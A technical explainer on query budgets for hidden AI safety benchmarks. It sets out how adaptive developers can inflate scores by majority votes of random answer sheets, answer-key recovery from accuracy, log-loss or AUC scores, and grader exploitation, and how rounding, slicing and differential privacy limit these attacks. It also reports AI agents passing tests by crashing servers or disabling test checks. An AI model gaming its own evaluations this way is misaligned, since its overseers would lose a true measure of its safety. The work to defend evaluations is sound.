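# Query budgets as a control on adaptive attacks against safety evaluations

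## What a query budget limits, and why a hidden test needs one

A query budget is the maximum number of times that a person, team, account or project may query an evaluation or a protected AI model, either in total or within some period. Competition organizers set one when they cap entries, companies that sell access to AI models set one when they limit requests per minute, and the owner of a secret test set does so by deciding who may run the test and when. These limits matter for AI safety because anyone who can run a test repeatedly and learn something about the result each time may be able to raise the score without improving what the test is meant to measure.

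Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. The grader, which turns the output into a score or verdict, can be an answer key, a program, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), a second AI model acting as judge, or a person. Anthropic describes graders written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to misgrade good answers that take an unexpected form. AI judges can handle open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary from run to run. Human graders set the standard for the others but are slow and expensive.

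A safety benchmark might have 1,000 items, each a prompt asking for help with something dangerous or illegal. A grader marks each of the model's replies as safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage marked safe. The benchmark's owner hides the prompts from outsiders and runs submitted models on them itself. This makes the items a holdout, a set of test items that outsiders can reach only through a controlled interface. In one query, a developer submits a model and gets back a score, such as 91.3 percent. The developer is adaptive if it uses the scores it has already seen to choose its next submission.

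Real benchmarks look much like this. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to bad financial advice. MLCommons holds 12,000 private prompts per language for the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the grader as a group of language models that jointly label each reply as violating or nonviolating. A thousand items is also an ordinary size. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a new program of hidden tests, and the first three listed in its *AITE Overview* have 641, 3,000 and 10,000 trials.

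### Two different jobs

One job of a query budget is to keep a test score accurate while developers respond to it. The score comes from a sample of 1,000 prompts, but the owner wants to know the true score, which is the share of safe replies the model would give on an endless supply of prompts of the same kind. A budget limits how much repeated queries can widen the gap between the two scores.

The other use of a query budget is to protect a deployed model. Here a query is a prompt from someone who wants, for example, instructions for a weapon, and the feedback is the model's reply. No hidden test set is needed. The budget limits how many prompts the attacker can try while searching for one that defeats the safeguard. The attacker doesn't care about the model's average behavior, because one harmful reply may be enough.

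A good benchmark score is therefore little help in setting the second sort of budget. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacking a specific model with adaptive techniques would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies than the AILuminate benchmark measures. They also describe exploratory work by the testing company PRISM Eval, in which an optimization procedure raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. This preliminary result doesn't establish a safe number of attempts, partly because each step may take many queries, but it suggests that an attacker who learns from each reply can improve very quickly.

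### Kinds of limit, and who adapts

A submission cap limits how many models or entries a participant can submit for scoring. Under the rules in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a participant in the main tracks may send one submission every four calendar months. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, limits how often teams can resubmit and, to a lesser extent, how precise a score they see, according to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a study of how to run a reliable leaderboard.

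A rate limit restricts requests per unit of time to a running service. OpenAI's limits include caps on requests and tokens (chunks of text) per minute and per day. OpenAI says they are meant to stop people flooding the service, share access fairly and manage load, which have little to do with adaptive search. A limit of 20 requests a minute, with no daily limit, still allows 28,800 a day. The limits apply to organizations and projects, so a business that builds on the service could have one abusive customer hidden among thousands. OpenAI advises such businesses to set usage limits for individual users, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for those who exceed them. Anyone judging whether a safeguard has an adequate query budget should calculate how many queries an ordinary rate limit allows in total before counting it as one.

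Holdout access rules set who may score a model on hidden items, and on what terms. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists a demonstration with 1,200 open prompts, practice tests, and an official test with the secret prompts. Developers may publish only official test results under the MLCommons name. NIST (2026) runs its new tests in a sequestered environment and requires participants to accept an agreement. It also posts every submitted system's results with the name of the organization that submitted it, which makes it hard to test many versions privately and publicize only the best.

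Most of the parties who adapt mean no harm. Developers adapt whenever they use a holdout to tune a model's settings or to decide when to stop training. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists both among the common ways of reusing a holdout. Competitors adapt to climb a ranking, and misusers adapt to get past a safeguard.

AI research agents, programs that carry out experiments on their own, adapt faster than any of these people can. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which an agent is told to optimize the public score. The agent edits a solution file, scores it with a fixed evaluator, records the attempt and repeats. It has a time limit but can run the evaluator as often as it likes within that time, so nobody knows in advance how many queries it will make.

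### Overfitting the items, or exploiting the grader

Suppose a developer's score on the 1,000 items rises from 90 to 94 percent over some months, but the model is no safer than before. One possible cause is test-set overfitting. The developer tried many small changes and kept those that raised the score, including some that helped only because of quirks in these particular prompts. The gain would disappear on 1,000 new prompts of the same kind.

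The cause may instead be grader error, a systematic fault in what the grader rewards. For example, the grader might mark as safe any reply that opens with a refusal, even if harmful instructions follow two sentences later. A model that has learned to write such replies will do just as well on fresh prompts, because the same grader marks those too. The owner needs new items to detect overfitting, but detecting grader error takes a better grader, such as an expert who rereads a sample of the replies.

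Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched the center's logs and found what they call grader gaming. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities, the agent succeeded by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic in at least 4.8 percent of logs. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents passed by disabling the checks inside the tests in at least 0.2 percent of logs. They separately count cases where a model looked up the answer online, which a query budget does not prevent.

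Graders can also wrongly fail a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better, and so failed the flight-booking problem as it was written.

The effect of a query budget on overfitting can be calculated. Each score reveals a little information about the n items in the test, a larger n dilutes that information, and replacing the items restarts the count. Grader error, by contrast, remains in a test ten times as large, or in next year's edition, if the grader stays the same. Fewer queries give a developer fewer chances to find the error by accident, but a developer who guesses it can exploit it without any earlier queries. The remedy is to repair the grader, and the budget helps by delaying exploitation until then.

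Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons keeps the grading models for its AILuminate benchmark confidential so that developers can't use them to filter a chatbot's replies and earn a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. But one of MLCommons's practice tests runs the practice prompts through the private grader, so a developer could study the grader's verdicts without using any queries on the secret prompts. A cap on official tests would protect the secret prompts, but MLCommons would also have to limit practice runs to protect the grader.

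### The baseline: models fixed in advance

How much error should one expect if nobody adapts? Suppose developers write down k models before anyone draws the test items. The owner then draws n items at random and scores all k models on them. For one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability that the score misses the true score by more than ε at 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is no greater than the sum of the k separate probabilities, which gives 2k·exp(−2ε²n), the form that appears in Blum and Hardt. Set this equal to b, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − b, every one of the k scores lies within

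ε = sqrt( ln(2k/b) / (2n) )

of the truth. With b = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Models fixed in advance (k) | n = 1,000 items | n = 12,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

The margin for scoring 10,000 models is less than twice the margin for scoring one, because it depends on k only through a logarithm. Scoring a million models would add only about 1.3 more points at n = 1,000. If real queries were like this, there would be little reason to limit them.

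The formula makes no assumption about how high the score is, so it is loose for very safe models. If a single model has no failures on 1,000 items, its true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, a much tighter bound than the formula's 4.3 points. The formula also covers only the chance error from which prompts the owner drew. Ghosh and colleagues judge that the grader is the largest source of error in AILuminate today, and the formula does not account for that error at any value of n.

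### Why the argument fails once scores guide the next model

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) calls the assumption behind this bound unrealistic, since analysts use previous results to choose models. The bound's first step, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a model chosen independently of the items drawn. Blum and Hardt write the adaptive case as a rule A that produces the next model from all earlier models and their scores: f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}). The scores R depend on the hidden items, so f_t does too, and its own score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its true score.

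In the running example, a developer submits a model that gets 900 of the 1,000 prompts right, then a variant that gets 907, and keeps the variant. The seven extra correct answers may reflect a real improvement or luck. Either way, every later version inherits a change that the developer kept because it scored higher on these particular prompts. After a hundred rounds, the final model is the result of many such choices.

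One can try to rescue the bound by counting every model the developer might have submitted had the scores been different, as well as the hundred it did submit. If each query returns only "keep" or "discard", a hundred queries allow about 2^100 different models. Replacing k with that number raises the margin at n = 1,000 from 6.4 points to about 19. This is an upper limit on the error, not a forecast, and returning a full numerical score at each round would allow many more models. But the number of queries is no longer inside a logarithm, so the margin grows roughly with its square root, and a developer who deliberately exploits the scores can make the error grow at about that rate.

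Statisticians knew about this problem long before leaderboards existed. Dwork and colleagues recall a 1983 simulation in which David Freedman generated data where no variable was related to the outcome, selected the variables that looked significant, and ran a regression on only those variables using the same data. The regression reported significant relationships. Dwork and colleagues note that it is easy to correct for a known list of hypotheses drawn up independently of the data. However, Freedman's list and the developer's both depend on the data.

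Hiding a test's prompts does not stop developers from adapting to its scores. It does prevent them from training on the prompts, which is the main argument for private test content in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues). Even that protection is incomplete, because testing a model through its maker's own service means sending the maker every prompt, which it may log. And even if no prompt leaks, developers still receive the scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) states that feedback breaks the independence of model and test set even when the test set stays hidden.

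Losing the guarantee does not necessarily make the scores wrong. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. But they doubt that experience with single-score leaderboards carries over to benchmarks that report many scores. AILuminate gives an overall grade and a grade for each of its 12 hazard categories.

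## Estimating what an adaptive developer can extract from scores

A developer who never sees a test's answer key can still work out much of it from the scores. One method combines random guesses into an answer sheet that scores well by accident, and another recovers the key item by item. Both show what a determined developer could do with a given number of queries, but ordinary competitors, who are trying to build better models, overfit far less.

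Suppose a safety test has n = 1,000 prompts, and a coin toss decided whether each would be a harmful request, which a model should refuse, or a harmless one, which it should answer. The correct responses form the answer key, and the developer can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. An answer sheet is a list of 1,000 guesses, "refuse" or "answer", and its score is the percentage that match the key. Any way of guessing would score about 50 percent on fresh prompts, so a score well above 50 on this test is test-set overfitting.

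### Voting with random answer sheets

Blum and Hardt describe a construction that needs no knowledge of the subject. The developer submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and then submits the most common answer to each item among the kept sheets. Sheets that score below 50 percent are just as useful, because swapping all the answers on a sheet turns a score of 48 into 52. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe a version of the vote that uses every sheet, counting it either for or against its own answers.

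The gain depends on how far a random sheet's score falls from 50 percent. Such a sheet has about n/2 correct answers, with a standard deviation of sqrt(n)/2, or 16 answers when n is 1,000. Its average distance from n/2 is about 0.4·sqrt(n), or 13 answers. So once the developer has swapped the below-chance sheets, each sheet is right on any given item with probability 0.5 + 0.4/sqrt(n), or about 51.3 percent when n is 1,000.

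Now take one item and count the k votes on it. Right votes outnumber wrong ones by 0.8·k/sqrt(n) on average, while chance moves that margin up or down by about sqrt(k). How often the majority is right depends on the ratio of these two numbers, which is 0.8·sqrt(k/n):

apparent accuracy ≈ Φ( 0.8 · sqrt(k/n) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point x standard deviations above its mean. When k is much smaller than n, the formula gives about 0.5 + 0.32·sqrt(k/n), so the false gain grows with the square root of the number of queries.

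For n = 1,000, the vote's apparent accuracy is about 53 percent after 10 queries, 60 percent after 100 and 79 percent after 1,000. A developer who just picked the highest-scoring of its random sheets would reach only about 52, 54 and 55 percent. Blum and Hardt's version discards the below-chance sheets, which wastes half the queries and lowers the vote to about 52, 57 and 71 percent. Feldman and colleagues give more weight to sheets that score further from 50 percent, which by the same reasoning raises the vote to about Φ(sqrt(k/n)), or 54, 62 and 84 percent.

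Hiding the prompts doesn't prevent this. A submitted model can compute a pseudo-random "refuse" or "answer" from the text of each prompt, using a different secret number in each submission. The final model recomputes all k answers for every prompt and takes the vote. As Feldman and colleagues point out, an attack that treats each item separately is easy to carry out without access to the items.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard like Kaggle's, with 12,000 random labels. The public score depended on 4,000 of them, and the attacker did not need to know which. The final answer sheet's public score was strongly inflated, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50 percent.

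The random sheets don't depend on each other's scores, so only the last submission is adaptive. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) proves that an attacker who fixes all k queries in advance can still match, up to logarithmic factors, the most that any adaptive strategy could gain. An organizer who holds back all scores until the end of a round therefore gets little protection if the next round uses the same items.

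### Recovering the answer key

The simplest way to recover an answer key is to change one answer at a time. The developer submits any answer sheet, then changes the answer to item 1 and submits again. If the score rises by 0.1 points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. Repeating this for each item reveals all n labels after n + 1 queries, counting the first submission.

Far fewer queries can be enough. There are 2^n possible keys, and each score takes one of n + 1 values, so k scores can distinguish at most (n + 1)^k keys. Telling every key apart therefore takes at least n/log2(n + 1) queries, which is 101 for n = 1,000. If the developer fixes the sheets in advance, the minimum rises to 166, because nearly all sheets score close to 50 percent and each score provides about six bits of information instead of ten.

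Mathematicians solved the corresponding design problem in the 1960s, as a puzzle about coins. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, a set of lecture notes from 2014, describes the puzzle with n coins, some of them counterfeit and lighter than the rest, and an accurate scale. The goal is to identify every counterfeit in as few weighings as possible, with all the weighings announced in advance. Each weighing reveals how many counterfeits are in the group on the scale.

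Finding the counterfeits among four coins takes three weighings. The first weighs coins 1, 2 and 4, the second 1, 3 and 4, and the third 2, 3 and 4, and each gives the number of counterfeits in its group. A counterfeit coin 4 adds three to the sum of these counts and any other counterfeit adds two, so the sum is odd exactly when coin 4 is counterfeit. Subtracting coin 4's contribution from each count leaves the number of counterfeits in each pair among coins 1, 2 and 3, which determines which of those three are counterfeit.

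The saving grows with the number of coins. The best designs need about 2n/log2(n) weighings when n is large, roughly twice the simple counting limit. An explicit design by Bernt Lindström covers 1,024 coins in 255 weighings. Kjos-Hanssen (2026) recounts these results in *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space*.

A developer can use an accuracy score as a weighing by comparing it with the score of a starting sheet. If the starting sheet has "refuse" for every item and the developer switches a group of items to "answer", the number of correct answers changes by the number of harmless prompts in the group minus the number of harmful ones. Since the developer knows the size of the group, it can work out both numbers. It can therefore recover all 1,024 labels with 256 queries, one for the starting sheet and 255 for the weighings. With only 100 queries, it can recover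 316 labels out of 1,000 and guess the others, for a score of about 66 percent.

These designs work best when the developer controls the answer to each item, as in competitions that publish the test inputs and withhold only the labels. Hiding the prompts makes these designs harder to use, but it isn't a reliable defense, because Acharya and Suresh extend their methods to tests whose items the attacker cannot see.

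### Scores that reveal several labels at once

Accuracy is a fairly uninformative score because every item counts the same. Many competitions instead ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss, the negative average of the log probabilities that the submission gave to the correct labels. A contestant can choose a different probability for each item so that every combination of labels produces a different score.

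Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, use prime numbers to recover the labels of test items from a single log-loss score. In their example, there are five items with labels 0 or 1, and the attacker gives label 1 the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. From the log-loss, the attacker can calculate the product of the probabilities given to the correct labels. Multiplying that product by 3·4·6·8·12 gives a whole number, here 165. Its only prime factorization is 3 × 5 × 11, so items 2, 3 and 5 have label 1 and the others have label 0.

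With unlimited numerical precision, one query of this kind would reveal a key of any length. Because computers round their numbers, a single query on an ordinary machine reliably recovered only up to about 10 labels. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore split larger tests into batches. With one query for every five labels, they recovered all 25,000 labels of a set of movie reviews in about 53 milliseconds of computation. They did not try to minimize the number of queries.

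In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) tried a similar method in a real competition. The task was to sort cervical scans into three categories. Kaggle allowed up to five queries a day and reported the log-loss on all 512 test images for each one. Whitehill recovered up to six labels per query and had all 512 after 98 queries, without training a classifier. This gave a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. When the final ranking added images that the leaderboard had never scored, Whitehill fell to 225th. The daily cap did not prevent the attack, since 98 queries take only 20 days at five a day.

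Another common score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives the example of a contestant who scores 0.985 on a test and knows that it has 45 negative and 55 positive items. These form 2,475 positive-negative pairs, so a score of 0.985 means that the contestant ranked at most 37 pairs in the wrong order. A positive item among the bottom seven would rank below at least 38 negatives, so the bottom seven must all be negative. By the same argument, the top 17 must all be positive.

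One AUC score thus reveals 24 labels with certainty, but this mainly helps a contestant whose ranking is already very good. Whitehill also tried to narrow down the whole answer key by listing every key consistent with the score, but this was practical only for tiny tests because the number of such keys grows exponentially with n.

### What slows extraction down

Organizers commonly round scores as well as cap submissions (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016, *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*). Rounding helps a good deal against log-loss attacks. Whitehill simulated a three-category test in which the scorer used an unknown quarter of the items. The attack got 93.6 percent of the labels right when scores were rounded to five decimal places, 59.4 percent with three, and 38.8 percent with one, which is not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

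The majority vote is much harder to stop this way. Blum and Hardt prove that it still works when each reported score is off by as much as 1/sqrt(n), which is 3.2 percentage points for n = 1,000. Rounding to the nearest 5 points still leaves about one random sheet in nine with a published score other than 50. Those sheets are the furthest from chance, and a vote among them alone scores about 75 percent after 1,000 queries. Rounding to the nearest 10 points defeats the vote at n = 1,000, because only one or two sheets in a thousand would have a published score other than 50.

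But a developer who controls individual answers can get around rounding of any coarseness. Suppose a model's published score is 90, rounded to the nearest 10. The developer can use binary search to find a switch of one answer that lowers the published score to 80, which takes about 10 queries. Just before that switch, the answer sheet has the fewest correct answers that still round to 90. From there, switching any other answer lowers the published score if the answer was right and leaves it at 90 if it was wrong. Each further query therefore reveals one label, and the whole key takes about 1,010 queries instead of 256. A leaderboard can also withhold small score changes altogether, as the Ladder does.

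Adding random errors to the score is also an incomplete defense. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered 12 labels from one log-loss score with small added errors, and six when the errors were about as large as the score. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single query can also recover labels from a broad class of other scores, however large the errors are. The proofs for log-loss rely on extremely precise numbers, which an organizer can refuse to accept.

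Feldman and colleagues show that a test is harder to overfit when each item has more possible answers. For a test of n items with m possible answers each, the largest false gain from k accuracy scores is, up to logarithmic factors, the greater of sqrt(k/(m·n)) and k/n. The first term applies while k is below about n/m. In that range, a developer needs about m/2 times as many queries as on a two-answer test to get the same gain.

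Acharya and Suresh's method shows why the advantage depends on m. The developer divides the items into about k blocks of n/k items and uses one query per block to learn which of two candidate answers is correct for more of its items. Each answer is correct for about n/(k·m) items in a block, so the two counts typically differ by about the square root of that number. Adding these differences over the k blocks and dividing by n gives an advantage of about sqrt(k/(m·n)). Xu and Liu, in *Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification*, find an upper limit of the same form for a stricter score, which counts an item only if the model gets it right under every small change to the input.

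Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test photos in 1,000 categories, starting from a model that was 75.1 percent accurate. Using the model's probabilities to guide the vote added only 0.42 points after 5,200 queries. Attacking only the 10,000 photos the model was least confident about raised the gain to 1.44 points, and choosing only between the model's top two guesses for those photos raised it to 3.0 points. On 50,000 random two-answer items, the weighted vote would gain about 13 points with 5,200 queries.

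A test where the only choices are to refuse or answer has m = 2, so it gets no such protection. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting in n only the items whose answers the developer is unsure of, and in m only the plausible answers to each. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the 1,000 prompts because it is right on 800 and guesses on the other 200. If the developer knows which 200 those are, it can keep the other answers fixed and run the vote on those 200 alone. After 100 queries it would get about 143 of them right, and the score would rise from 90 to 94 percent with no improvement on fresh prompts.

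The false gain from the vote depends only on the ratio k/n, so a test with 12 times as many items takes 12 times as many queries to inflate by the same amount. The table gives the expected false gain, in percentage points above 50, for 1,000 random two-answer items and exact accuracy scores. The last two columns assume the developer controls each answer individually.

| Queries (k) | Best single random sheet | Majority vote | Weighted vote | One answer at a time | Coin-weighing design |
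|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | under 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| 256 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 29 | 34 | 50 | 50 |

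## Calculating a budget from the size of the test set

The attacks above show how much damage a given number of queries can do. Someone setting a limit needs to calculate, from the size of the test, how many queries are safe whatever the developer does with the answers. The inputs are the number of items n, the largest error a that the owner will tolerate in any published score, and the acceptable probability b that at least one score is off by more than a. The result is k, the number of queries allowed.

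The calculation covers statistical queries, which ask for the average of some function over the test items, such as accuracy or the share of replies marked safe. Each score returned counts as one query, so a report with an overall grade and 12 category grades uses 13. The total, k, must also include queries from everyone whose scores might influence a later submission. If 50 teams may each submit ten times, each submission gets one score, and all scores are public, k is 500.

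### A fresh slice for every query

The simplest safe method is never to use an item twice. The owner divides the test at random into k slices and scores each submission on a new one. Earlier scores carry no information about the new slice, so the developer can adapt freely and Hoeffding's inequality still holds. Each slice has n/k items, and putting that number into the formula for models fixed in advance gives

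a = sqrt( k · ln(2k/b) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000, k = 100 and b = 0.05, each slice has 100 items and the error bound is 20.4 percentage points. If the developer had specified all 100 models beforehand, the owner could have scored each one on the whole test, with an error bound of 2.0 points.

The budget is the largest k that satisfies the formula for a chosen tolerance a. A test of 10,000 items allows 28 queries at a tolerance of 10 points and eight at 5 points. A test of 1,000 items allows three queries at 10 points and one at 5 points. The number of items needed grows slightly faster than k, and it quadruples when the tolerance is halved.

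Category scores make this worse. Suppose the owner of 12,000 prompts, spread evenly over 12 hazard categories, allows ten submissions and reports an overall score and 12 category scores for each. Each submission is scored on its own slice of 1,200 prompts, which gives a bound of 6 points for the overall score. But a slice has only 100 prompts from each category, so the bound for a category score is 21 points.

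As before, the formula is loose for very safe models. If a model has no failures on its slice of 100 test items, the upper bound on its true failure rate is about 7.3 percent. This bound holds with 95 percent confidence for all 100 queries at once.

An owner can also get by with fewer items by releasing scores in rounds. Submissions within a round can't be adapted to one another's scores, so they can share a slice, but each round needs new items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but only logarithmically with the number of queries. If the 100 submissions arrive in ten rounds, each with its own 1,000 items, the bound falls from 20.4 to 6.4 points. Allowing 1,000 submissions in the same ten rounds raises it only to 7.3.

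### Reusing the whole test

Slicing scores each model on a small part of the test. The alternative is to score every model on all n items and account for what the answers reveal. One way to do this is the counting argument from the first section. If a published score can take v values, and rounding moves it by at most r, the bound is

a = r + sqrt( (k · ln v + ln(2/b)) / (2n) )

An exact score on 10,000 items can take 10,001 values, so the bound for 100 queries is 21.5 points, slightly worse than with slicing. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) point out in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that answering k queries with exact scores while keeping the error within a takes at least on the order of k/a² items, as slicing does, because attacks like the majority vote can produce an error of size a with a number of queries proportional to a²n.

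Rounding to the nearest 5 points leaves 21 possible values and lowers the bound to 14.9 points, including the rounding error. This is a simple improvement on slicing, and Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, use both as baselines for more elaborate methods. But ten times as many queries still require about ten times as many items for the same bound.

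### Differential privacy and noisy scores

Adding random noise to each score can further reduce the number of test items needed per query. The theory comes from work on publishing statistics about people without revealing any one person's data, with test items taking the place of people.

Let M(S) be everything the owner publishes about test set S, including all k answers. The method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two test sets S and S′ that differ in one item, every way of choosing the queries, and every set O of possible outputs,

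P[ M(S) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(S′) ∈ O ] + δ

The probabilities come from the noise that M adds. (In the first section ε stood for the error margin, but here it measures privacy.) When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, replacing one item can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. A positive δ allows for rare outcomes where the factor is larger. Exact scores don't meet this definition, because if replacing an item lowers a score from 91.3 to 91.2, the probability of an output of 91.3 falls from 1 to 0.

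The amount of noise needed depends on the score's sensitivity, which is the most that replacing one item can change the score. An average of n numbers between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 1/n. A common choice is Laplace noise with scale s, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−|x|/s). Moving its center by 1/n changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(1/(ns)). With s = 1/(n·ε₀), that factor is e^ε₀, so a single answer is (ε₀, 0)-private. For 10,000 items and ε₀ = 0.01, the noise has a scale of 1 percentage point.

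The developer sees k such answers. Under basic composition their privacy losses add up, so together the answers are (k·ε₀, 0)-private. Keeping the total at a fixed ε requires setting ε₀ to ε/k, which makes the noise in each answer k times as large as it would be for a single answer.

Advanced composition gives a better total in exchange for a small δ. As Rogers and colleagues state it, k answers are together (ε, δ)-private with

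ε = k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) + ε₀ · sqrt( 2k · ln(1/δ) )

The square root of k appears because most of the evidence from the answers cancels. Each answer's evidence for S over S′, measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is never more than ε₀ in either direction. The noise makes some answers point toward S and others toward S′, so the total behaves like a random walk, where k steps of size ε₀ usually end about ε₀·sqrt(k) from the start. The total also drifts slightly toward the true test set, by an average of at most about ε₀²/2 per answer, and the formula's first term covers this drift.

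With ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, 100 answers have a total ε of 1.0 under basic composition and 0.53 under advanced composition. For 10,000 answers the totals are 100 and 5.8. When the drift is small, the owner can hold the total at ε with noise of scale

s ≈ sqrt( 2k · ln(1/δ) ) / (n · ε)

### From private answers to accurate ones

Privacy helps because the developer sees the test only through the published answers. Anything computed from private answers, without looking at the data again, is just as private. This includes the developer's next model, which can therefore depend only slightly on any one test item. As a result, the items behave almost as if the owner had drawn them after the developer chose the model.

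The transfer theorem makes this precise. If the published scores are close to the actual scores on the test items, and the method that produces them is differentially private, then they are also close to the true scores on the population that the items came from. Dwork and colleagues proved the first version, and Bassily and colleagues a sharper one. Write q_j(S) for the score of query j on the test, q_j(P) for its true score, and a_j for the published answer. In Bassily and colleagues' version:

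- if the method is (a, ab)-differentially private,
- and with probability at least 1 − ab every a_j is within a of q_j(S),
- then with probability at least 1 − O(b) every a_j is within O(a) of q_j(P).

The O( ) omits constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives a form in which a final error of a requires ε = a/64 and δ = ab/32. A tolerance of 10 points therefore requires an ε of about 0.0016.

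Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, found a simpler proof with much better constants. They imagine that, after the last answer, someone redraws the test set from all the sets that could have led to those answers, each with its proper probability. The published scores must be close to the average score over these possible sets, because the method promised accuracy without being able to tell which of them was real. Privacy ensures that this average is close to the true score, since the answers say little about any one item. Suppose that all the answers are within t of the test-set scores, except with probability g. Then for any positive c and d, all of them are within

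t + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the true scores, except with probability g/c + δ/d.

The required test size, n, follows from keeping both the privacy term, about ε, and the noise, roughly sqrt(k)/(n·ε), no larger than about a. Setting ε = a gives n of order sqrt(k)/a², ignoring logarithmic factors. *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) gives the precise form sqrt(k · log(1/(ab)))/a².

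Both advanced composition and the better transfer theorem contribute to this result. With basic composition, Dwork and colleagues need on the order of k/a² items, which is no better than slicing, and with advanced composition they need on the order of sqrt(k)/a^2.5. The extra half power of a arises because their theorem requires a very small δ, about 10^−88 for an error of 10 points and a failure probability of 5 percent. Bassily and colleagues need only a δ proportional to ab.

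Doubling the size of the test set roughly quadruples the budget under the noise method, but only about doubles it under slicing. The noise method's budget also shrinks faster as the tolerance gets stricter: halving the tolerance, a, divides it by about 16, compared with about four for slicing.

### What the published constants allow

For the running example of 10,000 items, 100 queries and 95 percent confidence, Jung and colleagues' bound is tightest when the added noise has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The total error is then about 28 points, compared with 20.4 for slicing. Of the 28 points, 14 cover the largest of the 100 noise values, 12 come from the privacy term and 2 from the failure terms.

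Rogers and colleagues bound the error in a different way, through the amount of information that the answers carry about the test. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, their bound can be written as

a = sqrt( u / (2nb) ) + s · sqrt( 2 · ln(4k/b) )

where u is the solution above 1 of u − ln u = 1 + k/(n·s²). The owner chooses s to make a as small as possible. In the example, s is about 2.7 points and the bound is 24.7. The theorem as printed has only half of the noise term and would give 18 points, which would beat slicing. That appears to be a slip, because the noise bound in the paper's own appendix gives the full term.

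The table shows how many queries each method allows if every published score must be within 10 points of the truth with 95 percent confidence. The noise column uses the formula above with the full noise term.

| Test items (n) | Fresh slices | Scores rounded to 2.5 points | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 40 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 220 | 410 | 260 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 4,100 | 21,000 |

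On these figures, noise gives a tighter bound than slicing once k is above about 190, whatever the value of n, because for a given k both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/sqrt(n). But with 190 queries on 10,000 items, either method leaves an error of 29 points, and reducing that to 10 points takes about 85,000 items. At a tolerance of 10 points, Jung and colleagues' bound improves on slicing only from about 146,000 items and 310 queries. Noise improves on rounding only from about 160,000 items and 670 queries.

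The choice of bound also depends on the required confidence. With 100,000 items, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.5 percent lowers the slicing budget from 220 queries to 178. The budget from Jung and colleagues' bound falls from about 150 to 100, and the budget from Rogers and colleagues' bound falls from about 260 to 11 because that bound's error grows with sqrt(1/b).

Most safety tests have between 1,000 and 12,000 items, which is too few for the noise method to guarantee much. Using fresh slices of the test set or rounding the scores is simpler and allows more queries. Even so, a guarantee to within 10 points is weak for a model that scores 95 percent.

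### The barrier near n² queries

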